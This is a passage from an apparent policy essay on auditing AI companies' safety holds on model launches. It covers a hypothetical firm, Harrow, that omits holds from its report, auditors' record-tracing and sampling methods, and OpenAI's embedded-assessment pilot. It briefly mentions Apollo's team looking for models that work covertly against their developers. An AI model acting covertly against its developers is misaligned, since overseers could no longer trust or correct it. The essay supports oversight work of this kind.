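Harrow also left two holds out of the paragraph. It reached "three" by treating the missing test in July and the defeated safeguard in November as ordinary requests for more work. If it published informal delays as well, a reader could notice the omission. The number of delays would rise from seven to nine, but the days lost would rise from 38 to 101, so the average delay would double from about five days to eleven. Two requests for more data don't usually add two months. A jump like that after a change in definition, or after a year with many holds, is a good reason to ask whether holds were reclassified as informal delays.

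Readers can catch an override missing from the published record by checking whether the company had time to meet each release condition before launch. Harrow's outside testers started a 14-day test on 2 March, but the company released the model on 11 March, before the test ended. The dates may come from different documents, such as the testers' report and the launch announcement.

Readers can also check the annual report against holds they already know about. If a company's chief executive mentioned a safety delay in an interview but the report lists no matching hold, either the report is incomplete or the delay wasn't for safety, and the company should be able to explain which.

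### What an auditor would need to see

An auditor who starts from the company's list of holds can confirm that each one happened, but will never find one that the company left out. Financial auditors know this problem well. To look for missing sales, they may start with shipping records and check that each delivery appears in the accounts. An auditor of holds should likewise start with records that the company keeps for other reasons and trace them to the list:

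- The review calendar, including cancelled and postponed meetings. A launch that disappeared from the calendar may have been on hold.
- Computer logs of when training runs stopped and started, and of when staff gained or lost access to a model. Managers have less reason to tidy these than to tidy a report.
- Minutes of the safety committee and the board, with the papers that members received. These would show whether an objection reached the people who made the decision.
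- Earlier versions of the launch schedule, to catch a company that planned a launch too early so that it could announce a hold.
- Interviews with testers and engineers whom the auditor picks. Informal delays often leave no minutes, but somebody usually remembers having to rerun a test.

An auditor can check all 24 launch reviews but would have to sample the minor updates because there are more of them. Suppose a company made 200 updates and concealed a hold on ten of them. An auditor who picked 30 updates at random would have about an 81% chance of including at least one of the ten. That is a good chance of catching repeated concealment, but if the company had concealed only one hold, the chance of picking it would be 15%.

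OpenAI already hosts outside assessors who could do some of this work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to the passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the assessors can see training checkpoints, source code, monitoring systems and technical documents, and can talk to the staff responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to look for signs that models work covertly against their developers. These assessments are valuable, but they examine models and safeguards rather than whether executives followed the launch rules. The list of materials that thezvi quotes doesn't include committee minutes or launch calendars.

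The pilot's publication rules would also need changes before they suited an audit of holds. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable, which is a good protection. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can often test a claim about a model itself, but staff memories may be the only evidence of an informal delay, so OpenAI could keep the delay out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose that OpenAI had declined and explain how this limited its conclusions, which would at least warn readers.

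thezvi welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors, but argued that it falls short of Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. For an audit of holds, the breadth of access matters less than the right to choose what to look at. An auditor with a narrow remit, the full calendar and a free choice of interviewees could do the job well.

State law could supply part of that remit. SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit, but OpenAI has since urged California's governor to add independent audits, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Ziosi and colleagues also want California to strengthen the bodies that evaluate frontier developers. If the state sets standards for these auditors, it could require that they be independent of the companies they check and have access to hold records. It would also have to put those records within the audit's scope, because even a well-qualified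 auditor won't report on holds unless asked to.

Audits in Illinois could cover holds more simply. If an auditor checks whether a developer followed its published framework, a developer that promised there to log its holds and overrides would have to show the log. The same promise would have some force in California, where SB 53 bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks. If a framework contains no such promise, the auditor has nothing to test on this point, so lawmakers who want these records checked should require them directly.

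### OpenAI's first annual report on its mission

OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General requires it to publish a yearly report on its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. A count of holds would fit in that report.

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed eight topics that the first report should cover. The topics included when and how the SSC had used its powers, the committee's part in the decisions that led to the attack on Hugging Face, how the company kept it informed of earlier incidents, and what staff and money it had. Not For Private Gain asked for specific numbers on staff and money so that readers could compare one year with the next. It also asked OpenAI to release the board resolution setting out the committee's authority.

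OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the report by early December 2026. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so if the first year runs from that date, the report is more than a month late. OpenAI might argue that the memorandum allows it until the end of the calendar year. The public still has only Kolter's testimony about the committee's use of its powers.

The report doesn't have to mention holds, and could be mostly about charitable grants and useful products. Not For Private Gain expects the grants to feature prominently because OpenAI has talked about them more than any other part of the nonprofit's work. The information the coalition requested about the SSC would take up very little space beside them. Kolter has already revealed that there were two formal delays, so OpenAI could add a row for each with its dates, trigger and outcome, along with the number of models the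 committee reviewed and a figure to replace "many other times".
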